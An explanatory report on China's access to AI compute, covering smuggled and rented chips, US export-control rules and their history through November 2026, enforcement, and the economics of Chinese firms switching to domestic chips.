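IFP puts smuggling at about 22% of China's AI compute this year, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, while Epoch AI puts it at about a third through 2025. The two estimates are closer than they look because Epoch AI's total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, if China had two million H100e at home and rented another million abroad, 660,000 smuggled H100e would be 33% of the domestic stock but 22% of the total. Because studies use different totals, a smuggling share from one can't be added to a remote-access share from another.

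### Rented chips

IFP estimates that China gets 24% of its compute by renting remote access to chips. ChinaTalk first estimated 36%, but in November 2026 its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. The share is larger for training, because rented chips usually sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. That is equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

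Distance to China hardly affects the speed of training a model on rented chips abroad, because the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk's argument in April that long-distance delays would probably prevent Chinese companies from training large models this way was therefore weak. The later article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for six of their leading models. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad may still limit some of what they can do on foreign servers.

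Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at places with likely Chinese tenants. From January to October 2026, the tracked sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e, more than eight times Horinger's present capacity. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented pool. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

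This supply could now shrink quickly. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, under the November 2026 rule, foreign data centres already renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies must get US permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. Mint reports that operators in South-East Asia are looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones, and that some in the industry expect smaller operators to smuggle their chips into China.

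### Investment, spending and revenue

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This comparison exaggerates the difference. Heffernan (2026) notes in *United States vs China* that it is complicated by China's government guidance funds, through which the state invests public money in industries it wants to promote. Private investment also excludes what established companies spend out of their own profits, which pays for much of the computing power on both sides.

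Data-centre spending is therefore a better guide to future compute. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, put the American figure at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with Microsoft's spending of about $80 billion in 2025.

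Goldman Sachs' figures put American companies' spending at about 7.5 times that of Chinese companies, close to the ratio of compute received. Some analysts expect Chinese spending to grow slightly faster, by more than 80% in a year compared with 76% for the American companies. The gap in dollars would still widen, because American spending starts so much higher. Chinese companies also get less for their money on the black market, where dealers can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI.

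Customers pay American developers far more than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The true American lead is larger, because the comparison leaves out what Google and Microsoft earn from AI. The Chinese companies make money from consumer apps, access to their models, projects for businesses and governments, and licence fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. Giving away their best models makes it harder to charge for them, as 80,000 Hours points out. The Chinese companies also have fewer users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

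The largest spenders in both countries, except ByteDance, can raise money on the stock market as well as from their profits. Z.ai, one of the newer Chinese developers, is publicly traded, and several Chinese chip designers plan to list. ChinaTalk observed that their prospectuses would give outsiders better counts of China's chips. News from one country can sharply move share prices in the other. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

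### Electricity

China generated about 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and the United States about 4,300, according to *US vs China*, a website that takes its figures from energy agencies and research groups. In 2025 China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, and the United States added about 60. Those capacity figures include wind and solar farms, which on average produce well below their full capacity, so they overstate how much steady power a data centre could draw. The wait for a new transformer, which a large site needs to connect to the grid, is about 48 weeks in China and 143 in the United States.

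American data centres used an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That was 4–5% of American electricity generation and just over 1% of China's, so China has far more room to expand.

China needs some of that spare capacity because its chips use more power for the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt its computers draw. The Decoder's figures for January 2026 (15 million H100e and just over 10 gigawatts worldwide) suggest a world average of up to 1,500. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, so the real difference could be smaller than threefold.

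Even at Horinger's efficiency, the 8.8 million H100e that IFP expects China to have in 2027 would need only about 18 gigawatts, or about 3% of the capacity China added in 2025, and part of that demand would fall on other countries' grids. Heffernan estimates in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. China is short of chips, so more electricity would not help it train a larger model today.

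Power is a tighter limit in the United States. Heffernan reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028, nearly as much as the 56 gigawatts of total capacity that ChinaTalk gives for the end of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment says that permitting rules and political opposition are becoming harder to overcome, although American projects still move faster than those in most other countries. If the shortage lasts, American companies may own chips they can't switch on, which would make their lead in hardware less useful. They can reduce the problem by building abroad, and the data centres in Malaysia that may soon lose their Chinese tenants already have power.

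China's electricity advantage would matter most if the country could also make chips in large numbers. It could then make up for weaker chips by running more of them, using amounts of electricity that American companies would struggle to get. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expects this after 2030, if China has mastered EUV lithography by then and American companies face worse power shortages. That date fits Epoch AI's view that China won't have advanced lithography machines of its own before 2030. The advantage could come sooner if Chinese factories greatly increase output with their older machines, or if Washington lets China buy many more American chips.

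## What has the United States forbidden, and how have the rules changed?

Sellers need a US licence to send China any AI chip above a set level of performance, many of the machines used to make advanced chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. The US government introduced the first of these rules in October 2022 and spent the next two years closing gaps in them. From 2025 it loosened some controls, dropping a worldwide rule and approving sales of a chip more than three times over the performance limit, then tightened controls again in November 2026.

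### How a chip comes to be restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

A multiply–accumulate operation (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the work in training or running an AI model. MAC_TOPS is the peak number of them a chip can do, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Manufacturers normally publish speeds that already include the 2, so TPP is the published speed multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs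 between number lengths, the highest value counts.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. In October 2023 BIS added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 100 chips with the new thresholds. The thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres work as follows.

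| TPP | Performance density | To export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25-day notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25-day notice |
| Any other combination | | Neither |

A seller who gives notice must wait up to 25 days while officials decide whether the shipment may go ahead or needs a full licence. Sellers of powerful gaming chips also need only give notice.

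Rhodium Group's *All In* explains that without the density test, a buyer could get round the 4,800 limit with a larger number of small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 on a die of 200 square millimetres has a density of 11.5, so it needs a licence. On a die of 800 square millimetres its density is 2.9, and it needs neither licence nor notice, but it would cost more to make and use more power for the same work. BIS also adds up the scores of all the chips on one circuit board, so a manufacturer can't pass the test by splitting a powerful chip into pieces.

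Nvidia's H100 scores about 3.3 times the limit on both tests. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. The US formula doesn't count skipped calculations, so the relevant speed is half as high, 989.4 trillion according to Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputing hardware. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. Dividing the TPP by the die area, 814 square millimetres according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, gives a density of 19.4.

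Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is 32 points below the level at which a chip of its density would need a notice. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, but with fewer working circuits. The idle circuits still take up space on the die, so switching them off lowers the chip's performance density as well as its TPP. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, the same figure that TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reported.

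Neither test counts memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 its fast memory without raising its score.

### October 2022 and October 2023

BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and supercomputers, the machines for making advanced chips, and some work by Americans that would help Chinese chipmakers. Their purpose was to slow China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own people, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire key machines.

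The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100, kept most of their computing power, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. Engineers can partly work around slower links, and Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2023 Chinese developers were training models on the H800 without significant problems. BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had barred.

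In October 2023 the United States dropped the link-speed condition and added the density test, which caught the A800 and H800. The new rules also made it harder for Chinese companies to buy through other countries. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a worldwide licence requirement for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exports to more than 40 other countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, also began to require a licence, whoever the buyer was.

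According to CSET, officials applying these rules would probably refuse a request for H100s from an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve one from a French cloud company's subsidiary there. They would probably review a request from a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

Foundries can't easily tell from a customer's design files how fast the finished chip will be, so in the 2023 package BIS also told them to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory if the customer is headquartered in China. A companion rule restricted more types of chipmaking machines and extended those controls to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

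### Machines and memory, December 2024

BIS next targeted what China needs to make its own AI chips. On 2 December 2024 it restricted more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory. The same day it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict sales to China by the South Korean companies that make most of this memory.

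The memory control requires a licence for any stack that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this generally does not restrict the old HBM2 standard but does restrict HBM2e and everything newer. The control does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, and the finished chip is subject to the ordinary tests for chips. Nvidia could therefore still send China an H20 with modern memory inside, while Huawei could not legally buy the same memory for its own chips.

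### The worldwide rule and its abandonment

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went globally. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have required licences worldwide for large numbers of advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS wanted to regulate the spread of large computing clusters as well as direct sales to China. Countries and companies that accepted security conditions would have kept their access, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

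A day later BIS issued its rule on foundries and packaging companies. The rule requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless, for example, BIS has approved its designer. As a result, a Chinese company can no longer get a restricted chip made simply by describing it as something else.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and US allies had objected to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement, but took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent time on them. Reuters links the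 growth of data centres in the region to this gap.

### The H20 reversal and the H200 decision

In April 2025 Nvidia said that the US government now required licences to export its H20 chip to China, out of concern that Chinese customers might use it in supercomputers. The chip was below every published threshold, so a company could design a product to comply with the rules and still lose the sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned against the decision. In July, according to a timeline by AFP, Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences and that the company would resume sales. By then the Chinese government was becoming the larger obstacle, and soon afterwards it reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the chip.

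President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to let Nvidia sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is 15,840, compared with 12,032 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. Trump said conditions on the sales would protect national security, but critics said the H200 would help China's armed forces and shrink the American lead in AI.

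Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the decision's effect. The B300, Nvidia's best data-centre chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell to China, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The latter gap is the same as under the 2022 rules. The H200 also gives Chinese buyers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the H20.

Trump said that 25% of the money from H200 sales would go to the United States. The government collects it through a 25% import tariff, which took effect on 15 January 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, the tariff applies to chips within narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, one of which fits the H200, but exempts chips imported for listed purposes such as use in American data centres. Chips bound for China pass through American customs because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the licensing rule requires an independent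 laboratory in the United States to test them first. The government may have chosen this roundabout method because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Under the licensing rule, which came into force the same day, American officials review sales of the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case. Besides the limit on China's share of shipments, the seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need. The seller must also report who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and describe the buyer's physical security. American officials have few ways to see what happens inside a Chinese data centre, so these last conditions depend heavily on the buyer's honesty.

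The Trump administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. If all of them were H200s, they would equal roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, half of what ChinaTalk estimated was inside China in April. Far fewer chips could have reached Chinese customers under these licences, because the buyer may cancel, the seller may lack supply, or Beijing may discourage the purchase.

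### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

In January 2025 BIS moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a section of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule rewrote. When the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, and that it covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

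The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies buy. The rule of November 2026 covered chips that they rent, and also formally ended the Diffusion Rule. Sources give different dates for the November rule because BIS released it in stages. BIS (2026) dated its press release 15 November, and the text went on public display on the 16th. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Existing operators have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

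The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for small projects, but frontier models take tens of thousands. Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing a large contract among several linked data centres that share work, because BIS counts them together. A data centre that buys chips for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company also needs a licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

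The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's later note, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers. The UAE is probably listed because the rule restores the 2023 licence requirement for much of the Middle East. Foundries also got stricter instructions, and fewer chip designers now qualify for the simpler checks. Designers headquartered in Israel no longer qualify unless BIS has already approved them.

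BIS maintains that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because its rules from that year covered chips exported "for" a Chinese-headquartered entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text did not say this covered rented computing power. Other evidence also goes against BIS's claim. In the 2023 rule, BIS itself asked the public what further regulation of cloud companies might be necessary, and CSET wrote at the time that Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign providers.

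BIS's authority could also be challenged in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

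### Enforcement

BIS relies on companies to check their own customers. A company is liable if it knows that a violation has happened or is likely, and CSET notes that the law treats one employee's knowledge as the whole firm's. A company that sees warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, must ask more questions before it ships. Under the November rule, one red flag is a foreign data centre that can't or won't say who its customers are, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

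American officials also visit foreign sites to check whether the chips are still there. Mint reports that only eight export-control officers did this work worldwide in 2025, and one of them, in Singapore, covered all of South-East Asia. BIS expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, including officers in Malaysia and Thailand, and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

An inspection helped produce the Supermicro case, the largest known smuggling case. Prosecutors charged three people, including a Supermicro co-founder, in March 2026. According to the indictment, an officer went to a South-East Asian warehouse in December 2025 to inspect servers that a company had bought, but saw dummies with stickers peeled off the real servers, which were already in China. The case is still before the court. If the allegations are true, smugglers take inspections seriously enough to stage fakes,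 and an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss them.

Washington can also act without a trial, as it did when it blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries in late November 2026, after an investigation of more than two years. The listing doesn't recover chips Megaspeed already has. Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company in June 2025, so the listing may have little effect on new supply.

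A blacklisted company may try to buy through an affiliate that is not on the list. In 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the blacklist to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025).

Megaspeed also became a political problem for Nvidia. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of ties to a former Megaspeed executive and returned 11 days later, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Reuters reported that the affair gave new momentum to several export-control bills. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for advanced AI chips and reports of any diversion. Nvidia offers optional software that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes making such checks compulsory. Congress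 may attach the bill to the annual defence act, which it is expected to pass in December 2026.

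## Why does the threat of being cut off push developers towards domestic supply?

A Chinese company that builds on Nvidia chips may lose its supplier at short notice, as the American restrictions of 2022, 2023 and 2025 showed. A company that expects further restrictions may do better with a weaker Chinese chip, even if it costs more. The Chinese government adds to this incentive with subsidies and orders. It was already pursuing self-reliance, which means replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones, before the American controls on AI chips began.

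### When a weaker chip is the cheaper choice

Suppose a Chinese cloud company needs enough chips for three years of growth. Nvidia's are faster, and its engineers already know how to program them. If either government stops the supply, the installed chips will keep running, but the company can't expand or replace broken ones, and it must quickly move its software to other hardware. Huawei's chips are slower, use more electricity and take more engineering work, so the company pays more for the same computing power, but they carry less of that risk.

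The company should switch if the probability of a cut-off (p) times the loss it would cause (L) is greater than the extra cost of domestic supply (C):

p × L > C, or p > C / L

As a hypothetical example, suppose Nvidia chips cost 100, Huawei chips that do the same work cost 140, and a cut-off would cost the company 200. The Huawei chips cost 40 more, so the company should switch if it thinks a cut-off is more than 20% likely (40 / 200). At a risk of 10%, the expected loss from a cut-off is 20, so Nvidia is still the better choice. At 30%, the expected loss is 60, so Huawei is better.

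An 8% chance of a cut-off each year adds up to about 22% over three years, which is enough to make this company switch. The rule also assumes that the company cares only about average cost. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it were cut off has reason to switch at a lower risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

A better American chip may not keep the customer. It widens the gap with the Chinese chip, which raises C, but it also gives the company more to lose if the supply stops, which raises L. If C rises to 60 and L to 300, the threshold is still 20%.

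A subsidy lowers the risk of a cut-off at which a company should switch to domestic chips. If the Chinese government pays 15 of the extra 40 that the domestic chip costs, the company pays only 25 and should switch at a risk of 12.5%. An official order to buy domestic chips works like a fine on the foreign chip. If a company that ignores the order loses state contracts worth 30, the domestic chip costs only 10 more overall, and the threshold falls to 5%. If the contracts are worth more than 40, the company should buy the domestic chip even if it sees no risk of a cut-off.

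Beijing can also cut off the supply by refusing to let foreign chips through customs. If there is a 15% chance that Washington will cut it off and an independent 15% chance that Beijing will, the chance that at least one does is about 28%. The two risks together would make the company switch, though neither would alone.

### Why early purchases make later ones cheaper

Orders for domestic chips can fund the next design, and a full order book makes a new factory less risky. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders it already has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

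Manufacturers also learn by producing, which can raise their yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so raising the yield from 30% to 60% halves the processing cost of each working chip. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected small gains in yield to let SMIC make several million logic dies for Huawei with a smaller share of its factories.

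The first buyers bear the cost of low yields and immature software, while later buyers benefit from the improvements without paying for them. Each company therefore has a reason to let others go first, which is an argument for the government to subsidize or order the switch. Once costs have fallen, the switch is hard to reverse. If experience cuts the extra cost of domestic supply from 40 to 20, the risk of being cut off that justifies choosing it drops to 10%. A company that switched when it put that risk at 25% should then stay with its Chinese supplier even if the risk falls to 15%.

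Software has a similar effect. Developers have spent years writing and tuning code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that they find Huawei's equivalent, CANN, harder to use, which raises their costs. Patel and colleagues say that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model in 2025. Much of this cost is one-time. A company that has rewritten its code and trained its engineers for CANN would have to pay again to return to Nvidia. Huawei has made the move cheaper by designing its Ascend 950PR to be more compatible with CUDA, according to Chan, though that could also make it easier to move back.

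Developers can switch to domestic chips one kind of work at a time. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips but uses Huawei's 950PR for inference, which is generally less demanding than training. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei chips first, because models around the world might then run best on non-American hardware.

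### Other ways to prepare for a cut-off

A company can also become more resilient, meaning better able to keep working after losing a supplier, without giving up foreign chips. A stockpile covers a short interruption or the time needed to find a substitute. Suppose the company in the example can spend 10 on a stockpile that would halve its loss from a cut-off, from 200 to 100. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

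| Chance of a cut-off | Nvidia chips | Nvidia chips and a stockpile | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 | 115 | 140 |
| 10% | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| 20% | 140 | 130 | 140 |
| 30% | 160 | 140 | 140 |
| 40% | 180 | 150 | 140 |

When the risk of being cut off is between 10% and 30%, the stockpile is the cheapest choice, so the company now buys Chinese chips only if the risk is above 30%.

Stockpiles of foreign parts have helped China's domestic chip production. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, which kept it supplied while SMIC raised its own output, according to Patel and colleagues. When Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it allowed about four weeks before requiring full compliance, and in that time Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend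 910C chips. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025.

Chinese developers can avoid both Washington's limits on shipments to China and Beijing's limits on imports by renting chips in another country. But the foreign data centres still depend on American suppliers, and Washington used that dependence to restrict these rentals in November 2026.

Buyers with no legal route can get chips through smuggling, but at a high price. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to a source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Some buyers get only a few chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military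 research and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a local company and rented more computing power through five contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. Stricter enforcement would push prices up further, so smuggling gives companies little security for the future.

Buying from several companies protects against a factory failure or a price rise at one of them, but it does little to protect against being cut off by Washington if all of them are subject to American rules, as Nvidia, AMD and Google are. A Chinese company therefore needs at least one Chinese supplier. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it developed, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei to train its next model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters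 from Nvidia desktop chips*.

Chinese companies also buy foreign chips that are weak enough to comply with the export rules. They have reportedly ordered more than 10 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for desktop computers, although Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years. In early tests, ByteDance and others found that large clusters of these cards can do the first stage of training for small models. But Washington can change the export rules, as it did with the H20.

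### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain power over smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. A country that can stop a trade has influence over a partner that would suffer without it, which Hirschman called the influence effect. The influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with the difficulty of replacing it, which together determine the loss L in the example above.

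Trade also strengthens a country by providing goods it needs, which Hirschman called the supply effect. A country can protect that benefit by stockpiling and trading with partners it trusts. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same motive today in countries that stockpile rare earths or try to make their own semiconductors.

Hirschman's theory is mainly about pairs of trading countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is about whole networks of companies. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and because large hubs are efficient and improve with experience. Businesses build the hubs for profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information from the companies that use it, or to shut a rival out. Farrell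 and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets a few guards watch every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect.

A government can use its authority over a hub only if it also has the laws and agencies to make companies obey. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, and with the internet. The United States and its allies could both watch SWIFT's traffic and cut countries off from it. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no institutions that could force its companies to shut other countries out.

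Washington can cut off chip buyers by refusing export licences, and can monitor them by making sellers report who will use the chips. Its authority extends to foreign companies such as TSMC and ASML.

A single company can't easily leave a network that everyone else uses. Farrell and Newman argue that countries stay in such networks only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that whenever one country uses a hub as a weapon, others have a reason to protect themselves. One of their examples is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that the United States cut off from its suppliers in 2018. That decision seems to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, four years before the first controls on AI chips.

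Countries that protect themselves from being cut off can harm others. In the economic model in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, each country can make itself better off this way, but without coordination they split up world trade and finance more than is efficient. The model also implies that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input, so a buyer can gain a lot of security from a modest alternative source. The paper's estimates cover whole economies, not AI chips, but the same reasoning suggests that China could greatly reduce Washington's power without replacing every American chip.

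### Beijing's plans and purchasing rules

China's two largest foundries, Hua Hong and SMIC, date from the 1990s and 2000 respectively. In 2014 the government set out to lead the world in all the main parts of the chip industry by 2030, according to Chan. That year it also created a national investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, and it added a second fund in 2019 and a third in 2024. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American controls.

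These policies mainly supported chipmakers, but in 2025 Beijing began putting more pressure on buyers. That July, shortly before the reported ban on buying the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied.

In January 2026, Chinese officials also told some companies that they would approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). They were also considering whether to require a minimum share of Chinese chips. By June, Beijing had told data-centre operators to get more than 50% of their chips from Chinese producers, and had told chip factories to get 50% of their tools from Chinese makers, according to CSET researcher Bresnick (2026) in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's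 AI Military Ambitions*.

The two governments also imposed conflicting conditions. Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, while Washington required Chinese customers to use them only in China. Tom's Hardware reported in May that H200 shipments had stalled at customs as a result.

In July Beijing allowed some purchases of Nvidia H200s. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). According to the same article, the limits were meant to protect China's chip industry and cybersecurity. Beijing wanted companies to use the H200s for training and favour Chinese chips for inference. This fits the decision rule, because the extra cost of buying Huawei's chips is lower for inference, where they compete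 best. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

The first H200s reached China in August under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

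### Did sanctions cause the turn to domestic chips?

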